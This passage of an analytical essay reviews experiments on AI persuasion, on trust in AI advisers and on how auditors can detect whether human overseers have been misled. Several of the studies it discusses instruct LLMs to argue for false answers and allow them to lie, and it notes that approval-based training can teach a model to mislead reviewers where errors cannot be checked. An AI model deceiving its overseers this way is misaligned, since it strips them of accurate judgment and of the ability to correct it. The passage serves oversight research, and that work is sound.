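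New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports on experiments suggesting that one conversation with a debunking chatbot could also make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about later events. The experiments ran shortly after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, and all 1,514 participants held conspiratorial beliefs about one of these events. The chatbot encouraged participants to examine their own reasoning and admitted when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion, so participants may have picked up the habit of doing the same. But the chatbot never argued for a conspiracy, so the experiments can't show whether doing so would make people more susceptible to later theories.

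### When the stated facts may be false

The difference between manipulation and learning may lie in how the AI changed someone's mind. We would suspect manipulation if charm or flattery changed it, and would be more inclined to call the change learning if evidence did. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested what makes debunking conversations work. Its two experiments involved 2,193 American adults who already believed a conspiracy theory, with an average belief rating of about 81 out of 100.

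The first experiment compared a standard debunking conversation, which lowered belief by 10.9 points, with versions that each changed one feature. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the researchers told the AI to inform rather than persuade, and by 13.8 when its answers were about half as long. It fell by 11.9 points when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, and by 9.1 when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds. None of these drops differed detectably from 10.9, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points.

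Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. It still told people that the theory was false, but used analogies, stories and appeals to emotion, such as asking them to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. These conversations contained fewer than one specific factual claim on average, compared with about thirteen in the other versions.

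In the second experiment, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message tailored to the person's theory lowered it by 11.8. A conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by only 1.4, so little of the effect came from answering the question twice. In the first experiment, most people whose belief had fallen cited facts and logic when asked what had persuaded them.

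All this suggests that debunking works mainly by giving people relevant evidence. In the 2024 study, a professional fact-checker examined a sample of the AI's claims and found 99.2% of them true, according to NZ Herald's *Chats with AI bots found to damp conspiracy theory beliefs*. People who give up a false belief because of true and relevant facts have clearly learned something.

But the misleading AI also supplied facts, or what looked like facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had another AI model with web access score each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). In the first study, the average was 70 for the misleading AI and 79 for the one that argued against conspiracies. About 20% of the misleading AI's claims scored below 40, compared with 10% of the debunking AI's. The two AIs changed people's beliefs by about the same amount, despite this difference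 in accuracy. Some participants may also have reached a truer belief partly through the debunking AI's false claims, in which case they would have been manipulated without being corrupted.

Political persuasion shows a similar pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. With those combinations, the AI made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 checkable claims across all conversations. Across the whole study, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate claims made an AI more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. So an AI could be persuasive while making a high rate of false claims, even though the falsehoods themselves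 may not have added to its persuasiveness.

The fact-free version of the conversation in *Just the Facts* also removed several things at once, including specific details, citations and precision. A made-up laboratory report has all of these. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to material that looks like evidence, but it can't show whether they would respond less if it were false.

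People need to respond to stated facts to learn much, but a fabricator relies on the same disposition. In one of the 2024 debunking experiments, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking moved further, by about 3.7 points for each standard deviation. They were more willing to follow evidence, which in this case was true. The result doesn't show whether they would also move further for invented evidence, which matters if a company wants to choose open-minded overseers.

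How much weight a stated fact deserves depends on what the adviser would have said if it were false. An AI's mention of a laboratory test is strong evidence if the AI would mention a test only when there was one, but no evidence if it would have described one either way. In the first study, the AI's side was chosen at random and the model was free to invent evidence for it, so a participant who knew this should have given its uncheckable claims very little weight. But participants had been told only that they would talk with an AI assistant, so they could reasonably assume that it would mostly tell the truth. Two people can therefore weigh an AI's claims in the same sensible way, and one will learn while the other is misled, because only the first person's AI is honest.

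## People advised by an AI that was always wrong

People who keep using the same AI can learn how far to trust it if they sometimes find out the right answers. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people do learn this. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers picked questions on which intuition often fails, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards too). When 90 students tried the questions beforehand, they got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

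Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In most of the experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, the assigned answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. The adviser agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth it always disagreed, and the main measure was how many people then adopted its answer. Participants were warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

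### Reliance with and without feedback

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about, and the adviser argued for the right answer with about half of them. It persuaded 95% of people if it had been right all four times before, 80% if it had been right twice and 61% if it had always been wrong. But some people would have changed such a shaky answer anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated how many from each person's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1:

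chance of switching anyway = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

This came to about 40% on average. The students had learned from the adviser's record, but many still followed it after four wrong answers in a row.

The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers. The adviser persuaded 90% of people when its earlier advice had all been right, 88% when it had been mixed and 89% when it had all been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how many people it persuaded in the end.

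Because these two experiments ran at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third in which they randomly decided which of 420 students would see the correct answers. The last question was also a harder test, because each student had already answered it correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had talked with the AI and seen the correct answers, 67% followed the previously helpful adviser and 21% followed the unhelpful one. Among those who had not seen the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

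The adviser was always wrong on the last question, so the 67% who followed it gave up a correct answer. They trusted it with good reason, because feedback had confirmed that its earlier advice was accurate. Among people whose adviser had been just as accurate but who got no feedback, only 38% made the mistake. With about 50 people in each group, a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. Feedback protected people from an adviser with a bad record, but it made people with a good adviser more likely to follow its first error.

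### Hints and human advisers

Half of the students in the third experiment had no conversation with the AI. They saw one line from "The LLM Assistant" that named one answer as correct and gave no reasons. Only 17% of them switched on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had talked with the AI. When students received feedback, a good record made the hints more effective too, and the planned analysis found no clear sign that a good record helped more in conversation than with hints. Students may have learned that the source tends to be right, and those who talked with it may also have been persuaded by its arguments.

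In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 (a later OpenAI model) or another participant with the same instructions to persuade. The researchers kept data from 386 adults recruited online, of whom 263 received advice, and all of these saw the correct answers. The last question was now one they had answered confidently, rightly or wrongly, and the adviser argued for the correct answer about half the time. Overall, people ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of conversations with a human.

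| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown | Persuaded on the last question after a perfect record | After a mixed record | After a record of only errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
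| 3: one-line hint | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

A perfect record helped the AI a great deal but made no clear difference for human advisers. If people only learned which sources tend to be right, it should have helped both equally, because both had been right equally often. The quality of the explanations may account for the difference, since people probably attribute a right answer to luck when the explanation is bad. When they had to argue for a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. People reported that the helpful humans and the helpful AI had said wrong things about equally rarely, but they were less willing to follow the humans' advice in real life.

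In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI won 83% of disagreements before it had any track record, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary of it until it proved itself. They conclude that trust in these systems starts high and mostly falls, if it changes at all. However, in one exploratory comparison, which matched the first and last conversations more closely on how often the AI was right, the share of disagreements it won rose from 74% to 90% after a perfect record. The evidence that trust rises is weaker than the evidence that it starts high, so an overseer may be vulnerable to bad advice from her first day.

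### When the truth had an advantage

On the unsure questions of the first two experiments, the AI had no truth advantage (the extra persuasion that comes from arguing for the true side). Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments and found that the AI persuaded 81% of people when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The advantage grew with people's confidence, and nearly all of it came from people who had started with the right answer. The AI could talk an estimated 82% of them out of that answer if they had been 50% confident, but only 60% if they had been 90% confident. People who had started with a wrong answer were only slightly harder to correct when they were confident.

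The study gives reasons for caution about choosing overseers for their confidence or expertise. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. People who reported more study of physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. Few of them had advanced training, so the result is weak evidence about real specialists.

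The advantage of true answers over false ones also depended on conversation. In the third experiment's early questions, one-line hints without feedback were no more effective when true than when false. Human advisers in the fourth experiment persuaded 65% of people of true answers and 33% of false ones. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, and this smaller gap fell just short of statistical significance. Part of the AI's overall advantage came from conversations in which it abandoned its position, which happened in 8% of those where it had to defend a falsehood but only once in the 1,467 where it had to defend the truth. Without those conversations, the pooled advantage also fell just short of significance, though the link with confidence remained.

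People who rejected the AI's errors did not always become warier of it. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, students accepted the AI's answer in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet students whose AI was always wrong followed it on the last question at least as often as the other students did. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

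Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found somewhat more learning. Their participants took a ten-question quiz and were paid for correct answers, while a partner argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. When the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, its success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success in arguing for right ones did not clearly fall. People also followed it less often after they had confidently resisted one of its false claims (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). Part of that gap may be because people who resist once are harder to persuade in general. But people's own knowledge may partly make up for not being told the right answers, at least when they have money at stake.

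### What an answer key can reveal

A loss of accuracy, the third sign, can reveal harm that the advised people do not notice. In the first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. In the second experiment, students rated how often their adviser had said something wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. An adviser that had been wrong about all four early questions got 4.0, the same as one that had been wrong about two. The always-right adviser got 3.0, so students had noticed some difference, but they were far from recognising that an adviser had misled them every time.

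When students saw the correct answers, they rated the always-wrong adviser at 5.6. Even then, they thought it was about as likely that the adviser had made mistakes as that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

As in the conspiracy experiments, an auditor would have learned almost nothing from drift. In the first experiment, 82% of people adopted the AI's answer to the last question when it was false, and 76% when it was true. An auditor with the answer key could see which people had moved from a right answer to a wrong one.

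Comparing overall scores can still miss the harm done by wrong advice. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people who worked alone got 70.2% of answers right. People with Claude as a partner got 82.4% right on questions where it argued for the correct answer and 55.1% where it argued for the wrong one. Claude had an even chance of arguing either way on each question, so these figures average out at about 69%. An auditor who compared only the totals would have concluded that Claude had hardly affected anyone. To find the harm, she would have to score the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer separately.

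The choice of test items also affects how scores change. On the last question of the third experiment, every student had started with the right answer, so scores could fall but not rise. If an insurance company retested its overseer only on cases she had once judged correctly, she would probably get a few wrong even if she had never used the AI. The company could measure this ordinary loss by giving the same test twice to an unexposed reference, meaning a comparable reviewer who had not read the AI's arguments.

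### From checkable cases to uncheckable ones

The insurance company mainly wants to know about contested cases like that of the omitted clause, which have no answer key. If the company mixes questions with known answers into the overseer's work, such as whether a policy covers flooded cellars, and later tells her which she got right, she will probably learn when to trust the system on those questions and score well. But nobody can give her such feedback on the contested cases, where she is closer to the students in the second experiment, who followed a good adviser and a useless one about equally often. The company would therefore be wrong to infer from her good scores that she also knows when to trust the system on contested cases.

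This is an inference from the experiments, not one of their findings, because every question Jones and colleagues asked had a known answer. But their third experiment shows how the reassurance could arise. Among students who saw the correct answers, the always-right adviser changed students' minds in 74% of disagreements in the first conversation and 90% in the fourth. Each change replaced a wrong answer with a right one, so an auditor who stopped there would have seen people learning from a good source. On the next question, the same adviser talked 67% of the students out of a correct answer.

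To carry a result from the checkable cases to the others, the company needs to assume something about both the AI and the overseer. In simple terms, the damage is a product of two shares:

share of verdicts made worse = share of cases where the AI argues against a right verdict × share of those where the overseer gives way

Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI argues against a right verdict in 5% of audit cases and the overseer abandons it in 20% of those. Then 1% of her audit verdicts change from right to wrong. If the shares are 15% and 60% in contested cases, 9% of her verdicts there change from right to wrong. The company can apply the audit result to contested cases only if neither share is much higher in them.

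The overseer could accept false claims more or less often than the students did, because she is judging a different subject. The students resisted false claims better when they were confident of the right answer, and an overseer may be much surer about policy wording than about what counts as dishonest. She might also resist more if she holds strong views on honesty. Jones and colleagues doubt that their results extend to politics and ethics, where people often care more about their position than they do on a topic like helium balloons.

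Trust earned on one subject seems to carry over in part to others. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. The AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks, and people saw the correct answer after every trial. Someone who finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. But people can also trust the same AI differently on different tasks. The 20 participants in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) trusted one AI agent less with drafting emails than with low-stakes advice. The company may therefore learn something from an audit on policy wording about how far its overseer trusts the system on honesty. But if the system is excellent on wording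 and poor on honesty, the trust that carries over will do harm.

The overseer may also recognise the audit items. Questions about policy wording have short answers that she can look up, and once the company has told her the right answers a few times, she will know which kinds of case it checks. She may then read the system's explanations of those cases more carefully, even if she has no wish to cheat. In the experiments, nothing marked the last question as different from the four before it, so the results can't show how much better people do on questions they expect someone to check.

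The assumption would fail most seriously if the AI argued differently where people can check it, because both shares could change at once. Training can cause this without anyone intending it. If reviewers can catch errors only on questions with known answers, training on their approval will discourage errors on those questions and reward whatever convinces reviewers on the rest. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness. The AI's arguments may also change with the side it defends. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, the AI made misleading statements in 68% of the cases where it argued for a false answer and 5% of those where it argued for a true one. An overseer who has mostly seen the system defend true answers has had little practice with its arguments for false ones.

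The company could test part of the assumption by treating some checkable cases as if they were uncheckable. For example, it could give the overseer feedback on questions about floods but none on questions about theft, and write the theft questions to look like ordinary contested cases so that neither she nor the AI could tell that anyone had the answers. If she did well on floods and badly on theft, the company would know that her audit scores don't carry over even between two subjects with answer keys. If she did well on both, it would have somewhat better grounds for trusting her on honesty too.

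## A month of judging news with an accurate AI assistant

An auditor with an answer key can show that bad advice has made someone's answers worse. But before she treats lost accuracy as a sign of corruption, she needs to know how often accuracy also falls when the advice is good. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 67 people who judged news over four weeks with an AI assistant that steered them towards the right answers throughout.

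Each news item was a picture with a headline, and was either genuine or an AI-made fake. The researchers drew 55 items at random from an existing collection, ran them through the assistant and removed the six that it misclassified. The assistant was GPT-4o with a web search, and its instructions were to persuade people of the correct answer. Participants completed three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4, and each session had three steps:

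1. They judged four items on their own, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed the same items with the assistant, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again.
3. They judged four new items on their own.

People were about 21 points more accurate with the assistant than before they used it. Those who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with a right answer kept it in 99%. An auditor looking for drift would have seen people defer to the AI in about four out of five disagreements, even though they were right to defer.

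On the new items, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy before the conversations was 6.8 points lower, but that fall was not statistically significant. The third sign, lower accuracy, therefore appeared in people whom the AI had been steering to correct answers, so it does not by itself show manipulation.

Nearly all of the fall in accuracy came from fake items. In the fitted trends, accuracy on fake items fell by about 26 points over the four weeks, while accuracy on real items fell by about 3 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

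Some participants felt they had learned a lot. Rani and colleagues put 18 of the 67 in a group that began sceptical of the assistant and came to trust it. One of them wrote in week 4 that it had taught them to check a story against several credible sources. That is sound advice, but participants couldn't apply it on a test that showed only a headline and a picture, so the test may have missed something useful. There was very little to learn from some conversations. In one about a fake item on the World Economic Forum, the assistant answered questions about the forum's founder and aims but never pointed out anything wrong with the picture or headline.

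### Dependence, fatigue and chance

Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the assistant and stopped scrutinising suspicious items themselves, though they also mention fatigue. Their measure of how often people expressed agreement with the assistant rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the month. But it counted keywords including "okay", "sure" and "yes", which bored people also type to end a conversation. Participants' written comments are also inconclusive. Rani and colleagues quote one person's admission of having been "fairly passive" as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

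Fatigue could explain the fall, because the new items came at the end of a 40-minute session. But they came at the end in week 0 too, so this explanation works only if people tired more in the later sessions, perhaps because the novelty had worn off.

The results are too imprecise to establish the researchers' claim that the harm arose mainly within each session and that people partly recovered in between. They base this claim on the fact that accuracy fell less before the conversations. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points if we treat them as independent. People may instead have got worse at the whole task, for example because the study bored them.

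The small number of items is another problem. Each session had only four new items, so a fall of 15.3 points means that people got about 0.6 fewer items right on average. The researchers drew the items from a pool of only 49, and their statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between items. If a few hard fakes came up more often in week 4, they could account for part of the fall. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) describes people who had only played Tetris but were better at telling true news from fake a week later, probably because the later test used easier items.

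Four items are also far too few for judging an individual overseer. An overseer whose accuracy stays at 70% will score lower on a second set of four items than on the first about 35% of the time. Even if every misled overseer scored lower, the likelihood ratio would be only about 2.9 (100 ÷ 35), which would raise a 20% prior probability that an overseer was misled to 42%. With 100 items in each test, chance alone would produce a fall of 15 percentage points or more only about 1% of the time.

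Dropout probably did not cause the fall, because Rani and colleagues compared the same 67 people in every session. They had recruited 105 people, of whom 28 left before the end and 10 failed attention checks. But those who stayed may differ from those who left. If the most easily bored people left, for example, the fall might have been larger in the full group.

The most serious gap, which Rani and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody did the same task for a month without AI. The control groups in the studies that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed are a partial substitute. People in these groups judged news before and after playing Tetris or doing nothing, and their ability to tell true news from fake hardly changed in any of the five groups. This suggests that repeated testing alone does not make people much worse, but these participants did not have long conversations about each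 item.

### When people stop trying

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that provide better evidence that accurate help can reduce later performance. In the first, everyone worked through twelve fraction problems, and about half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each solution, so people could type "answer?" and get the correct answer at once. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and because wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

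| Experiment | Solved alone after AI help | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants could pass that test by copying the AI's answers, so more of them remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a test taken without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained significant, while the gap in skipping was no longer significant.

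In each experiment, the gap in skipping was about half the gap in problems solved. So even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, giving up would explain only about half of the loss. The rest could come from careless work on the problems they attempted, or from lack of practice, since the people without AI had just worked through all the earlier problems themselves.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarifications and 89% for those who said they hadn't used it. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may have chosen hints.

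These experiments show that people can do worse after 15 minutes of accurate help, without anyone arguing them into a false belief. But they don't fully explain the news study. Its participants had also just used the assistant when they judged new items in week 0, so an immediate loss of effort would have lowered their scores in both weeks. Loss of effort could explain the drop between those weeks only if it grew over the month.

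Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, offers a way in which it could grow. He proposes that people check the evidence less as they come to believe that an assistant is reliable, and that they learn mainly from the checks they make. He models the belief as a weighted average:

perceived reliability = (weight × initial estimate + verdicts seen to be right) ÷ (weight + verdicts seen)

Suppose someone starts out believing the assistant is right 70% of the time and gives that estimate the weight of ten verdicts. Each participant discussed twelve items over the month. If the assistant is right about all twelve, the estimate rises to (7 + 12) ÷ 22, or 86%. A person who checks less as the estimate rises would check less in week 4 than in week 0, so people could learn less from an accurate assistant than from one they know to be fallible.

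But Trattner assumes that people learn from an independent source whether each verdict was right. Participants in the news study heard the answers only from the assistant. In the experiments with advisers that were always right or always wrong, an adviser's record made no detectable difference when people got no feedback. Trattner has also tested the theory only in simulations.

Lack of practice is a better explanation for why people didn't improve than for why they got worse. Trattner cites experiments on judging the nutrients in meals, in which people answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation and explanation. They learned no more than people who were told only whether their answers were right. Participants in the news study also answered before hearing from the AI, so their learning little isn't surprising. That three sessions made adults forget how to spot a fake is less plausible.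 If the decline was real, falling effort seems a more likely cause, though without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to the AI.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

An overseer may have become worse at telling good cases from bad, or readier to give one of the two answers. Overall accuracy combines these two changes, and an auditor needs to separate them. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that someone deciding whether a radar blip is a plane or static faces the same trade-off. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each change.

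Suppose every news item leaves a person with some impression of fakeness. Fake items leave a stronger impression than real ones on average, but the impressions overlap. The person calls an item fake if the impression is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions of fake and real items, in standard deviations. The response criterion (c) is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages, so a positive c means the person is reluctant to call items fake.

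Both can be calculated from the share of fakes that the person calls fake and the share of real items that she wrongly calls fake:

d′ = z(fakes called fake) − z(real items called fake)

c = −½ × [z(fakes called fake) + z(real items called fake)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(15%) is −1.04. The formulas assume that impressions of real and fake items follow bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, a change in the threshold can also change d′.

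Suppose, with invented figures, that a person starts by calling 70% of fakes and 30% of real items fake. Here are two ways in which her verdicts could change:

| | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | Accuracy with equal numbers of each | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Case A | 50% | 30% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Case B | 50% | 15% | 67.5% | 1.04 | 0.52 |

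In both cases the share of fakes she catches falls by 20 points, so an auditor who tested her only on fakes could not tell the two cases apart. In Case A she still rejects as many real items as before, and her sensitivity has halved. In Case B she has become more reluctant to call anything fake, but her sensitivity is almost unchanged. If only one item in ten were fake, her accuracy in Case B would rise from 70% to 81.5%.

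The news study looks more like Case A. If participants had only become more reluctant to call items fake, they should have judged more of the real ones correctly. Given the starting rates in the table, a 26-point fall in accuracy on fakes with no loss of sensitivity would have come with a rise of about 18 points on real items. The estimated change on real items was a 3-point fall, and the margin of error allows a rise of at most about 9 points. A change in criterion alone therefore seems unlikely, unless people were already right about nearly all the real items.

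Sensitivity can fall because an overseer has stopped using a skill she still has. Suppose the person in the example examines half of the items as carefully as ever and calls 30% of the others fake without looking at them properly. She will call 50% of the fakes and 30% of the real items fake, as in Case A. To find out whether an overseer has lost the skill or stopped using it, a company could let her rest and then pay her for correct answers on a new test. If her sensitivity recovers at once, she probably still has the skill.

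An auditor who tracked only sensitivity would miss some kinds of corruption. If the insurance company's system persuades its overseer to be more lenient about omissions in general, she may approve more replies, both honest and dishonest, while her d′ stays the same. Her criterion will have shifted towards approving the AI's replies. Whether that makes her judgment worse depends on how many of the replies are dishonest and how much harm each kind of error does.

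### Games that made players more suspicious

A dispute over games that teach people to spot misinformation shows that a change in criterion can also look like learning. In Bad News, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player produces fake news and tries to win followers with six techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. Go Viral! is a shorter game about Covid-19. Their designers hope that people who have met these techniques in a game will resist them elsewhere, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus.

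*Good News about Bad News* reported clear evidence that the first game works, with players rating misleading headlines 0.60 standard deviations less reliable. But players may have become better at recognising misleading headlines, or they may just trust all headlines less.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed that experiment and others from five papers to separate the two. They replaced d′ with a measure that does not assume bell curves. It is roughly the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the data from *Good News about Bad News*, it rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among players and from 0.70 to 0.71 in the control group, and neither change was significant. But the players had become clearly more inclined to rate everything as false.

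The combined results were similar. Discrimination between true and fake news improved by 0.17 standard deviations in the groups that played a game and by 0.09 in the control groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tendency to rate news as false rose significantly more among players (0.57 standard deviations) than in the control groups (0.16). Much of what had looked like learning was therefore greater suspicion of all news. The reanalysis can't show whether players began to demand more evidence before believing a headline or found every headline less convincing.

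Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos of this kind improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, had co-written some of the original studies. The critics have since tested the game again, using true and fake headlines from India, and found no evidence that it improved discrimination (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025, *Re-examining the bad news game*).

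Noise may explain why the two reanalyses disagree about discrimination. In the 2023 one, players improved by 0.08 standard deviations more than the control groups, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so the games could have had a modest benefit that went undetected. The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain, because the earlier reanalysis found a substantial increase and the later one found none. The later one covered more experiments and included videos, which may account for some of the difference.

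Even if the games do increase suspicion, their designers may be able to correct it. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that people are better at telling misinformation from other content when the games include feedback exercises.

The insurance company could run into the same difficulty if it taught its overseers to recognise manipulative arguments. Suppose that after the training an overseer rejected 85% of dishonest replies, up from 70%, but also rejected 50% of honest replies, up from 30%. If the company looked only at the dishonest replies, it might conclude that the training had worked, but her d′ would still be about 1.04, and customers would be waiting longer for honest replies.

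## Federal judges before and after economics courses

Most contested court rulings have no agreed right answer, unlike news items, which are either real or fake. By the early 1990s, almost half of working United States federal judges had taken a short course called the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges. Their attendance dates and decisions are on record, so Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, could compare the same judges' rulings before and after the course.

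Henry Manne, a legal scholar, started the course in 1976 and it ran until 1998. He belonged to the law-and-economics movement, whose members judge a legal rule by the incentives it creates and by whether its benefits exceed its costs. They would hold someone liable for an accident, for example, if the person failed to take a precaution that was worth its price:

cost of the precaution < probability of the loss × size of the loss

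The course lasted three weeks at first and two weeks later, and classes sometimes ran from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. Judges studied supply and demand, property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics. The teachers included economists of the left and right, such as Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman. But George Priest, who often taught there, recalled that Manne "did not provide for too much balance" and kept the liberal economists to harmless topics. A former director remembered that Samuelson usually lectured on personal investment.

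Corporations and pro-business foundations paid for the course. Judges stayed free at a beachside hotel and could bring their families. In 1980 the Washington Post counted 105 corporate contributors and remarked that these companies almost always had a case before some federal judge. Manne later described writing to eleven major corporations with a pitch that stressed antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and price-fixing. Each soon sent $10,000.

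### How the comparison works

Federal district courts hold trials and sentence offenders. Circuit courts hear appeals from the district courts, usually in panels of three judges. Both kinds of court assign most cases at random, so a judge who has taken the course should get the same mix of cases as her colleagues in the same court and year. Ash and colleagues confirmed that trained circuit judges did not sit on more economics cases than they had before the course. Other researchers have found signs of non-random assignment in four circuits, but the main results held when those four were excluded.

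A simple comparison of judges who attended with judges who didn't would mix the effect of the course with whatever made some judges want to go. Ash and colleagues instead compared each judge with her own earlier record, then subtracted the change among her colleagues over the same years, because the law and the cases change too:

effect = (her rate after − her rate before) − (colleagues' rate after − colleagues' rate before)

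In an invented example, a judge votes against government agencies in 50% of cases before the course and 66% after it, while her colleagues go from 50% to 54%. The estimated effect of the course is 16 − 4 = 12 percentage points.

The colleagues in the main comparison all took the course too, but in other years. Judges who never attended made a poorer comparison because they already ruled differently beforehand, and some of the younger ones had probably met the same ideas in law school. But colleagues who had not yet attended would soon do so and catch up, so the comparison can measure only short-run effects. It also can't show how judges who stayed away would have responded to the course.

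The comparison also requires that judges did not sign up because their views were already changing. The organisers admitted judges in order of application, and from 1977 until the late 1980s more applied than the course could hold, so some waited for a later session. The appointing president's party did not predict the year a judge attended, though the judge's age did. An insurance company could make a stronger comparison by randomly assigning the month when each overseer starts reading the AI's explanations.

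Ash and colleagues also checked whether any changes began before the course. They found none in the language of opinions or in prison sentences, but judges were already voting against agencies more often in the three years before they attended. This trend disappeared in some versions of the analysis, such as when the researchers allowed each judge a separate long-term trend. They still concede that some judges may have been moving that way anyway. The Intercept (2018) quoted an earlier version of the study that described a "sharp and sudden increase" in votes against agencies, a stronger claim than the later evidence supports.

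### What changed, and how certain it is

The main estimates cover roughly six years before and after the course for circuit judges, and five years before and after for district judges. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Change after the course | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in circuit opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
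| Circuit votes against labour and environmental agencies | +15.7 points | 2.6 to 28.8 |
| Conservative circuit votes, economics cases | +30.4 points | 4.9 to 55.9 |
| Conservative circuit votes, other cases | +5.9 points | −8.6 to 20.4 |
| Circuit votes against antitrust claims | +1.3 points | −28.9 to 31.5 |
| Convicted offenders sent to prison | +6.1 points | 0.6 to 11.6 |
| Length of prison sentences | +19.6% | −0.1% to 43% |

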